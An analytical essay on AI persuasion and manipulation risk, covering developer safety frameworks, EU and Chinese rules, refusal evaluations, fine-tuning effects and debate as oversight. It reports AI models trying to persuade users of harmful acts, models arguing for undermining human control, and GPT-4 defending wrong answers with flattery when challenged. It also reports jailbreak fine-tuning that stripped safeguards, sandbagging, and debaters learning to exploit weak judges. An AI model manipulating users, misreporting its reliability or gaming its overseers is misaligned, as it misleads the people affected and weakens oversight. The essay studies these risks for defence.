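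OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, such as covert influence operations.

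The announcement doesn't specify which criterion persuasion fails. It may be measurability, or the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Suppose a cigarette company's adviser persuaded 10,000 smokers not to quit at 40, all of whom would otherwise have succeeded. At WHO's figure of nine years of life expectancy each, they would lose about 90,000 years of life in total. But the deaths would be spread over decades, so the harm wouldn't be instantaneous.

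The decision divided the people whom Fortune (2025) interviewed. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be leaving persuasion to society and regulators, or to its ordinary usage rules. A critic called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An anonymous safety researcher thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said the risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a model helping someone make a chemical weapon.

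In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category, which OpenAI uses for risks it doesn't yet know how to measure. This is a good objection. Persuasion is hard to test, but that is a reason to distrust a low score rather than evidence that the risk is small. OpenAI's research categories do include other abilities it couldn't yet test well, such as sandbagging and autonomous replication. Google's experiments with 10,101 people also show that a developer can measure at least some manipulation.

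New Californian and European rules have since led OpenAI to include manipulation in its documents again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with those rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for each of the other three risks. It gives no tiers for manipulation because it considers its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

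Monitoring suits some kinds of misuse better than others. An influence operation that runs hundreds of accounts may leave a recognisable pattern, but a cigarette company's health adviser could run on a single account whose conversations about smoking look ordinary. Monitoring also detects misuse only after it has begun, and a popular adviser could manipulate thousands of people before anyone notices.

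OpenAI may revise its approach again. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework after its models approached or crossed some of the original thresholds. The changes it described covered monitoring, security and earlier safeguards in training, but not persuasion.

### Rules for the model's own behaviour

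OpenAI's main safety framework does not cover persuasion, so the company depends more on the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine people's autonomy.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which include honesty and human agency. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take on more consequential work, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the basic prohibitions hadn't changed.

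Some of the new examples deal with manipulation through selective information. In one, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. A good reply explains what supporters and critics of the decision think, while a bad one quietly slants its account towards the user's politics. The Spec also covers users who may regret what they are about to do, such as sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will want later as a decision they have already made. By that standard, the health adviser could ask the smoker whether he will be glad tomorrow that he smoked this cigarette, but it couldn't decide that he "really" wants to quit and secretly steer him towards quitting.

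Anthropic's constitution limits Claude to legitimate ways of changing people's minds, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution's test for influence that has gone wrong is whether Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person about it. An adviser could comfortably tell the smoker, "I'm giving you these figures because I think you're underestimating your chances," but would find it much harder to say, "I'm mentioning your daughter because guilt might make you do what I want."

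Anthropic is cautious partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging each of them slightly towards its own views could affect a whole society. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI mostly writes principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

The disclosure test is good at catching hidden motives, but it depends on the model's judgement of its own conduct. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models that had learned to encourage drug use nearly always justified it as good for the user. A model like that might disclose its reasons without discomfort. The test also covers only Claude's own attempts to influence the person it is talking to. When a user asks for a persuasive letter to send to someone else, Claude instead has to weigh the harm the letter might do, and often it can't check what the letter is for.

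Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. In March 2026 OpenAI described the Spec as partly a target for its models' behaviour, and didn't claim that they already met it perfectly. It said much the same of the October edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers for adherence to published rules of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best average, at 84% on Anthropic's rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's, but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. Both models are old now, so their scores may not describe current models, but GPT-4.1's results show that a model can follow its developer's rules fairly well on average and still be weak on manipulation.

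### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

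Article 5 of the EU AI Act concerns what a system does, so a developer can legally sell an extremely persuasive model. A cigarette company that secretly instructed its AI adviser to exploit a smoker's doubts would probably break the law. But if a clinic's AI adviser used guilt to make the smoker quit, Article 5 probably wouldn't apply, because quitting doesn't harm him. The EU bans manipulation only when it involves harm, and leaves the rest to other laws and to developers.

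The word "effect" in Article 5 matters for systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, read the article as covering such systems. The Act's preamble partly supports this reading, since it doesn't require a company to have intended significant harm. But the article also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and it isn't clear whose purpose counts when manipulation emerges from training on users' ratings.

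Investigators could also struggle to prove that the adviser's lie about a midnight deadline affected the smoker's decision. A transcript can show the lie, but not what he would have decided without it. Comparing many users with a control group wouldn't settle what happened to one man, so investigators would have to argue from the transcript and his own account.

The EU also has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models, which requires signatories to assess the systemic risks of harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. The companies then decide whether each risk is acceptable and add safeguards if it isn't. A company can therefore comply without making its model less persuasive, if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its public summary under the code, estimates the severity and likelihood of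 harm for the other three risks, but says that its method for assessing manipulation is still at an early stage. It is unclear whether the European Commission will accept this.

China has paid more attention to emotional dependence. Its rules for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have banned providers from designing a service to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them addicted. It would also have banned them from using emotional traps to push people into unreasonable decisions. An inspector can look for a forbidden design goal in a company's plans and training rewards without working out what would otherwise have happened to each user. But a company that rewarded its adviser only for good ratings could truthfully deny having such a goal,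 even if the adviser learned to make lonely people dependent on it.

### Do models refuse to persuade people of terrible things?

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which tests whether a model will try to persuade someone when an operator tells it to. The tested model talks with a second model that plays a user with an initial opinion. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the tested model tried to persuade the user. Because no human takes part in the conversation, researchers can test requests that would be unethical to test on people.

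The test covers 600 topics in six categories. They range from harmless facts and opinions, such as "cake is better than pie", to conspiracy theories, attempts to undermine human control ("you should grant me root access to the system") and clearly harmful acts such as kidnapping. In 2025, every model complied with requests to persuade users on the harmless topics, and many complied on the harmful ones too. GPT-4o mini tried to convince a user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to recruit a user for ISIS.

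In a 2026 follow-up, Kowal, Timm and colleagues found that the newer GPT and Claude models had improved greatly. The table shows both sets of results.

| Model | Year of the report | Attempts to persuade on the most harmful topics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2025 | About 30% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | Roughly 60–90% |
| GPT-4o after jailbreak-tuning | 2025 | Nearly all |
| Recent GPT and Claude models | 2026 | Almost none |
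| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | Nearly all |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the topics may differ between rows. But that is unlikely to explain an improvement this large, which shows that developers can train models to refuse such requests without first making them bad at persuasion.

Google's results are less reassuring. After the researchers told Google about the problem in 2025, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 soon complied more than 50 percentage points less often with requests to persuade people on extreme topics. Yet the newer Gemini 3 Pro complied nearly every time. The fix may not have carried over, or the two tests may have differed in some important way. In either case, a developer can't assume that a new model will refuse just because the previous one did.

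Google is also the company with a formal threshold for manipulation. That threshold depends on how well a model could manipulate people, whereas APE measures how readily it tries. A model could therefore agree to every request on the list and stay below the threshold if it wasn't very good at carrying them out. Some of Gemini's replies went against Google's policies for how the model should behave, but those policies are separate from the *Frontier Safety Framework*.

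In the jailbreak-tuning row, researchers set out to defeat GPT-4o's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. It then almost never refused a request, even about torture or mass murder. The researchers didn't need to steal the weights, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. Google's security level is meant to stop people from copying or altering the weights without permission, so it wouldn't stop a customer who has permission to fine-tune the model. The developer would also have to inspect customers' training data and test the fine-tuned models.

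### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Chang and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a freely available model with about 7 billion weights, would try to persuade people without being told to. They removed APE's instruction to persuade but kept the simulated user, who doubts some claim. They then checked whether the model's first reply argued for the claim.

They first tried *steering*, adding a pattern to the network's internal numbers while it runs to bring out a trait. They extracted patterns for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personalities. The steered models displayed these personalities but didn't reliably try to persuade more often. They then built a pattern for persuasion itself from 36 pairs of replies, in which one reply tried to persuade and the other didn't, but steering with it made no reliable difference either.

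This result matters for capability limits because one way to remove a manner of speaking from a model is to find its direction inside the network and suppress it, as Atil and colleagues did with toxicity. If adding the best available direction for persuasion doesn't make a model more persuasive, subtracting it may not make the model less persuasive. But the evidence comes from one small model, and a better method might find a more useful direction.

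Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained one copy of the model on stereotypically evil replies. They trained another on ordinary persuasive arguments about harmless subjects, after removing all 280 deceptive arguments from a collection of 1,294. The table shows how often each version argued for the claim without being told to persuade.

| Type of claim | Original model | Trained on evil replies | Trained on harmless persuasion |
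|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The model trained on evil replies predictably behaved badly. The results in the last column are more worrying because that model's training included nothing harmful or deceptive. When a user said that kidnapping and torturing people is wrong, the original model agreed, but the one trained on harmless persuasion replied that such extreme measures may sometimes be necessary to protect others.

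The rise from 0% to 4% is weak evidence by itself. If that category contains about 100 claims, the rise is only four replies, which could be chance. The increase for conspiracy theories is far too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from one training run on one model, which is small and old by current standards. A larger model with more safety training might not react the same way.

A clinic could easily repeat this experiment by accident if it fine-tuned its adviser on a thousand honest, well-written arguments for giving up smoking to make it more convincing. The adviser might then become more inclined to argue for whatever claim comes up, including a false one about vaccines. An honest adviser doesn't need persuasion training anyway, and these results add another reason to skip it, since the training can change how often a model tries to persuade people as well as how persuasive it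 is.

### What a clean score would prove

If a model makes no attempt to persuade on any of 100 randomly sampled harmful requests, we can be 95% confident that it complies with at most about 3% of such requests. But APE's topics aren't a random sample of what people misusing a model would ask for. Its code and topics are also public, so a developer could train a model to refuse those specific requests. The model would then score well on APE, but its score wouldn't show much about how it handles other requests.

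A clean score wouldn't show that the model never manipulates people, either. APE sorts conversations by what the model argues for and counts any attempt to persuade, whatever the method. An adviser that used guilt to argue for quitting smoking and one that patiently corrected a false belief would both be making permitted attempts on a harmless subject. When the user doubted a harmless fact, a low score was the bad result, since a good teacher would argue for the fact. In the version without instructions, the original Qwen model did so 91% of the time, and the figure fell to 6% after training on evil replies.

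To test for manipulation, evaluators also have to look at how the model persuades. Akbulut and colleagues did this by counting eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, in Gemini's replies. Their method would flag the guilt trip that APE misses, but APE would still be needed to flag an invitation to join a terrorist group if it sounded calm and factual and contained none of the cues. Neither test would reliably detect an AI adviser that misled users by choosing which true facts to present.

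The developer also has to decide when to repeat the tests. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it decides whether to do another based on whether the model has gained abilities that could undermine the case for accepting it. But Chang and colleagues more than doubled their model's rate of arguing for conspiracy theories with a training run of at most four hours on a single graphics processor. They didn't measure whether the model had become better at changing minds. If it hadn't, a check for new abilities would miss this large change in its behavior.

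## Which strategy still works when the model is more capable than its user?

Developers can release a better model every few months, but its users stay much the same. Whether a model is more capable than its user depends partly on who the user is. The health adviser may answer questions about varenicline better than the smoker could, but not as well as his doctor. It may also predict the smoker's reaction to a remark better than he can. A good enough model would do both better than almost anyone.

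These advantages weaken different defences. A smoker who knows nothing about varenicline can't check the adviser's figures, though he may notice that it is pressuring him. A doctor who smokes can check them, but she may not notice that the adviser mentions her father's death whenever she hesitates. If the adviser has an advantage in both knowledge of the subject and insight into the person, neither defence is reliable.

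Knowing the subject helps a little. In the expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that confidence in the truth also helps. Models argued equally persuasively for true and false answers when people had little confidence in their initial answers, but were less successful with a falsehood when people were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of all initial answers were both confident and correct.

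The table shows whether each main measure still works as models become more capable in general, whether it depends on the user noticing manipulation, and how much useful help it takes away.

| Measure | Survives rising ability? | Depends on the user noticing? | Help it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing by tests that the model is a weak persuader | No, this fails first | No | A model weak enough to pass would probably explain badly |
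| Short, slow replies and no personal data | Partly | No | Full answers, and follow-up over months |
| Labels, warnings and advice to challenge the model | No | Yes | Almost none |
| Trained rules against manipulation | Yes for blatant requests, doubtful for subtle manipulation | No, but graders have to notice | Little |
| No reward for changing the user's mind | Mostly, though the graders become the weak point | No, but graders have to notice | Some of the incentive to explain well |
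| A rival AI that checks replies | Only while the rival keeps up | Partly, since somebody has to judge | Time, and the price of a second model |
| A system confined to a subject with few people in it | Yes, while it stays confined | No | Conversation |

### Why proof of weakness expires first

An inability argument depends on people being able to resist the model's influence. If models get more persuasive as they get more capable, and people don't get more resistant, every such argument will eventually fail. A claim that training never rewarded the model for influencing people doesn't fail for this reason, because it doesn't depend on how good the model would be at it.

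How long the argument holds depends on how models' persuasiveness grows, which researchers dispute. The best early evidence for a plateau came from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*. They had 24 models write 720 messages about ten American political issues, and tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to owe their small advantage to writing coherently and staying on topic, so a model that already does both reliably would gain little from being larger.

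Those were single messages, however, and the *Science* study found a clearer gain in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power is 1.59 points more persuasive. If $C_0$ is the computing power behind a model that scores $P_0$, then a similar model trained with $C$ should score about

$$P = P_0 + 1.59 \times \log_{10}(C / C_0)$$

Doubling the computing power adds only 0.48 points, so each extra processor adds less than the one before. But a developer that keeps multiplying its computing power by ten will gain another 1.59 points each time.

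Post-training can make a model more persuasive much faster than scale can. According to the formula, matching the 3.5-point gain between two versions of GPT-4o by scale would take about 160 times the computing power. Suppose a regulator accepts advisers that score below 12 points, and a clinic's adviser scores 9. Reaching the limit through scale alone would take about 77 times the computing power. A single post-training update could take the adviser there in a day, even if no one was trying to make it more persuasive.

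Newer evidence also suggests that general ability is only part of the explanation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A chatbot raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. A conversation gives a persuader more time than a video does, but an earlier study of an older Claude model in a similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

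Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their ranking fits that conclusion less well. Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments. Grok 4 was the least persuasive overall, even though xAI had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a hard exam covering many subjects. Differences in companies' post-training could easily matter more than differences in general ability.

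The same experiments show how quickly a test of persuasion can go out of date. The instruction to persuade with information worked best in the *Science* study, but with GPT-5 it shifted opinion by only 11.0 points, compared with 20.4 for a plain request to persuade. An evaluator who relied on the previous year's best instruction would have missed nearly half of GPT-5's measured effect. Methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, may also become less effective as models improve. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* lists this among the institute's findings about its own methods, though the institute had not yet caught a model sandbagging during its test runs.

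### Is there a limit to how far people can be moved?

There are reasons to expect a limit to how persuasive AI can be. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that evolution favoured people who could manipulate others and avoid being manipulated, so strangers shouldn't find many easy tricks that work on us. Attempts to develop extreme forms of manipulation, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success. Even in the expert study, where AI did better than everyone else, 52% of people who had opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking with AI.

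The essay's own counterargument is that these limits apply mostly to brief contact with people we don't trust. A spouse or close friend probably changes someone's views far more than a canvasser does. The main constraint on this kind of persuasion has been the shortage of human time, which doesn't limit an AI companion or assistant. The AI's influence also doesn't have to be permanent, as long as the person comes back before it wears off.

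A limit on how persuasive one conversation can be doesn't necessarily limit the combined effect of many. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. If 40% carried over each month and the effects of separate conversations added up, the total effect of having one conversation a month would level off at $1/(1-0.4)$, or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. Nobody has shown that the effects do add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

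One experiment suggests that stronger models also gain more from a longer exchange. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), models with one chance to persuade had average gains ranging from almost nothing to 0.23 on a seven-point scale. With three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27. However, the audience was a small Llama model, so this is weak evidence about people.

A plateau in AI's persuasive ability would support the inability argument only if it came below the level at which a model can do serious harm. In text conversations, AI is already more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, so a plateau at today's level would still leave developers with very persuasive models.

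Restrictions on a model's inputs and outputs should last somewhat longer than an argument that the model is unable to manipulate people, because a limit such as a 55-word cap stays the same however capable the model is. But a more capable model could choose those words better, so the cap that made AI and coached debaters equally persuasive in 2026 may not do so with a later model. Withholding personal data has a similar weakness, because a more capable adviser may infer more from a remark like "I only see my daughter on Fridays".

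### What happens when the user pushes back

The usual advice to anyone who doubts a chatbot is to question it. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of what happened when professionals did so. It followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. The 72 may be those who tried to check the model's answers.)

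When consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation or pointed out an inconsistency, it first gave more statistics to support its original conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more transparent, but didn't change its conclusion. As they asked more questions, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. It defended its recommendations this way even when they were wrong.

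The log alone isn't enough to prove that challenging the model caused all this, because people probably pressed hardest when its answers were worst. GPT-4 is also an old model. But the pattern shows a problem that making the model more polite wouldn't solve. When the smoker doubts a figure about varenicline, an adviser that is right should give him more evidence. If an adviser that is wrong would also give him what looks like more evidence, its response doesn't help him tell whether the figure is correct. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a response that is equally likely either way multiplies the odds by 1. An adviser that always gives in would be just as uninformative, and QwQ came close to this when instructed to please the user.

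Users' impressions aren't much help either. In the expert study, the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Labeling a message as AI-generated may even backfire. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more receptive to a message opposing their view when told it came from AI. Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. People should still know when they are talking to a machine, but a label can't be the main protection.

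The researchers who studied the consultants recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI "judge agents" criticise a model's output. The smoker can check the Cochrane figures by looking them up, but he can't do that with a remark about his daughter.

### When the graders fall behind too

Trained rules and changes to the reward don't require the smoker to notice anything, and they don't automatically get weaker as a model improves. Kowal and colleagues found a contrast between Gemini 3 Pro and recent GPT and Claude models, which suggests that, for blatant requests, the developer's safety effort matters more than the model's capability.

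Subtle manipulation is harder to prevent because someone has to recognise it during training. If training doesn't reward the adviser for changing the smoker's mind, it gives a more capable model no more incentive to manipulate him than a less capable one, though habits picked up in pretraining may still lead it to do so. But training still rewards the model for winning over the clinicians who grade its replies. They know more about varenicline than the smoker does, but a sufficiently capable model would know more than they do. The path-specific objective, which leaves a user's changed beliefs out of the score, has the same gap, and a proof that every reply gets checked helps only as far as the check can detect manipulation.

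Constraints on how a model is used hold up better than limits on its persuasive capability as the model becomes more capable, provided the people or programs enforcing those constraints can keep up with it. Having a second AI challenge the first might help them.

### Checking one AI with another

In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers to a question and a less capable judge picks the winner. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend against a good opponent than the truth is. The judge only has to recognise a flaw in an argument once the other debater has pointed it out.

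*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% unaided, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

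That seems odd if persuasion is the danger. A toy model, with invented numbers, shows how it can happen. Let $m_T$ and $m_F$ be the amount of good material available for the true and false answers, and let $s_T$ and $s_F$ be the skill of the debaters defending them. The judge leans towards the truth by

$$s_T m_T - s_F m_F$$

Suppose the true answer has 3 units of material, the false one has 2, and each side's effect on the judge is its material multiplied by its skill. If both sides have skill 1, the judge leans towards the truth by 3 − 2 = 1. If both have skill 2, the lean doubles to 6 − 4 = 2. But if only the liar has skill 2, the lean is 3 − 4 = −1, and the judge picks the wrong answer.

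This result counts against removing persuasive skill from AI systems generally, because an honest debater needs it too. The result also depends on the opponent being similarly strong, and on there being better arguments and evidence for the truth. The second condition may become harder to meet. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders, and suggests that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. But the persuaders in that study had no opponent, so it doesn't show that the advantage would also shrink in a debate.

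Later experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on obscure scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides of each debate. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no reliable change. Debate clearly did better, but judges who read one were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy to 65.3%.

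Debate was less reliable when a weaker model replaced the human judge. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. Carro and colleagues also review work in which training debaters against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics but taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests a possible reason for the mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic made the judge substantially better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting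 errors and made no difference to the judge's performance.

In those two pairings the judges also stopped checking the critic's objection and just summarised it. A clinician who only glances at a green tick from a second AI could make the same mistake. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and nobody knows yet whether the finding extends to subjects where correctness is harder to verify. But a single independent critique did almost as well as a full debate with rebuttals, so the check could be fairly cheap to run.

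Debate is much better at showing whether a claim is true than whether a true remark is manipulative. Suppose the clinic has a critic read each reply before the smoker does. If the adviser claims that the last free place goes at midnight, the critic can check the booking system and report that nine places are free. The critic can't refute the remark about the daughter, because it is true. The critic can object that it is a guilt trip, but the adviser can answer that honesty about family is sometimes necessary, and somebody then has to decide who is right.

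The critic should probably not be a copy of the adviser. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended a position they already favoured. If both copies favour the same false answer, the one arguing for the true answer will be less persuasive. A critic from another developer might not share that bias, but it might also be weaker. Elasky and colleagues cite research on four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as that gap widened. The critic therefore has to improve along with the model it checks.

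### Systems that have no use for people

A system confined to a subject that has little to do with people avoids much of this problem. Making AlphaFold better at predicting protein shapes doesn't make it better at exploiting guilt. The protection comes from limits on what the system has learned and can output, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing manipulation. Telling a general chatbot to discuss only proteins doesn't provide the same protection, because the chatbot has still learned about people from its training data.

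The clinic could use a confined system for part of the adviser's work. A small model could take a smoker's age, daily cigarettes and medical conditions, and estimate his chance of quitting with each treatment. It would contain some facts about smokers, but nothing about how a father reacts to a reproach, and it could output only numbers. Those numbers might be wrong, and a cigarette company could bias them, but the clinic could check them against whether real patients quit.

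This approach removes what makes the adviser worth talking to. Such a system can't explain why two failures mean very little, or answer the man when he wants a cigarette at two in the morning and no nurse is awake. The approach is therefore a lasting option for narrow scientific and technical work, and for components of a larger service, but a poor substitute for an adviser.

Withholding knowledge of people may not work for an AI that does general scientific reasoning. In his discussion with Garrabrant, Shah expected an AI to learn such reasoning far more easily from people than from scratch. Learning it from people would also teach the AI about them.

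### One developer's restraint doesn't bind the others

However well either strategy is designed, a developer can apply it only to its own models, so a cigarette company can use someone else's. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make this easier. UK AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

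These figures don't measure persuasion. The gap may be even less of an obstacle there, since a reply selector made a small Llama model more persuasive in the *Science* study. So if leading developers made their own models less persuasive, people looking for a manipulative one might have to wait only a few months, or not at all.

Either strategy protects the people who use a careful developer's products, which matters a great deal to a smoker who has chosen the clinic's adviser. For everyone else, the choice of strategy matters. If careful developers remove persuasive skill from their models, careless developers still have skilled persuaders, and nobody has an equally skilled critic to answer them. In the toy model, this is the case where only the liar has skill 2. If careful developers instead constrain how their models use that skill, those models can still argue back.

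The drawback of that advantage is that if a few companies control the most persuasive models and decide which positions they will argue for, those decisions could tilt public debates even when everyone has equal access to the models. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then pass from the people who use persuasive AI to the companies that supply it. A rule about which causes a model may support gives its developer a say in who wins those debates, unlike a rule against manipulation, which restricts how the model argues.
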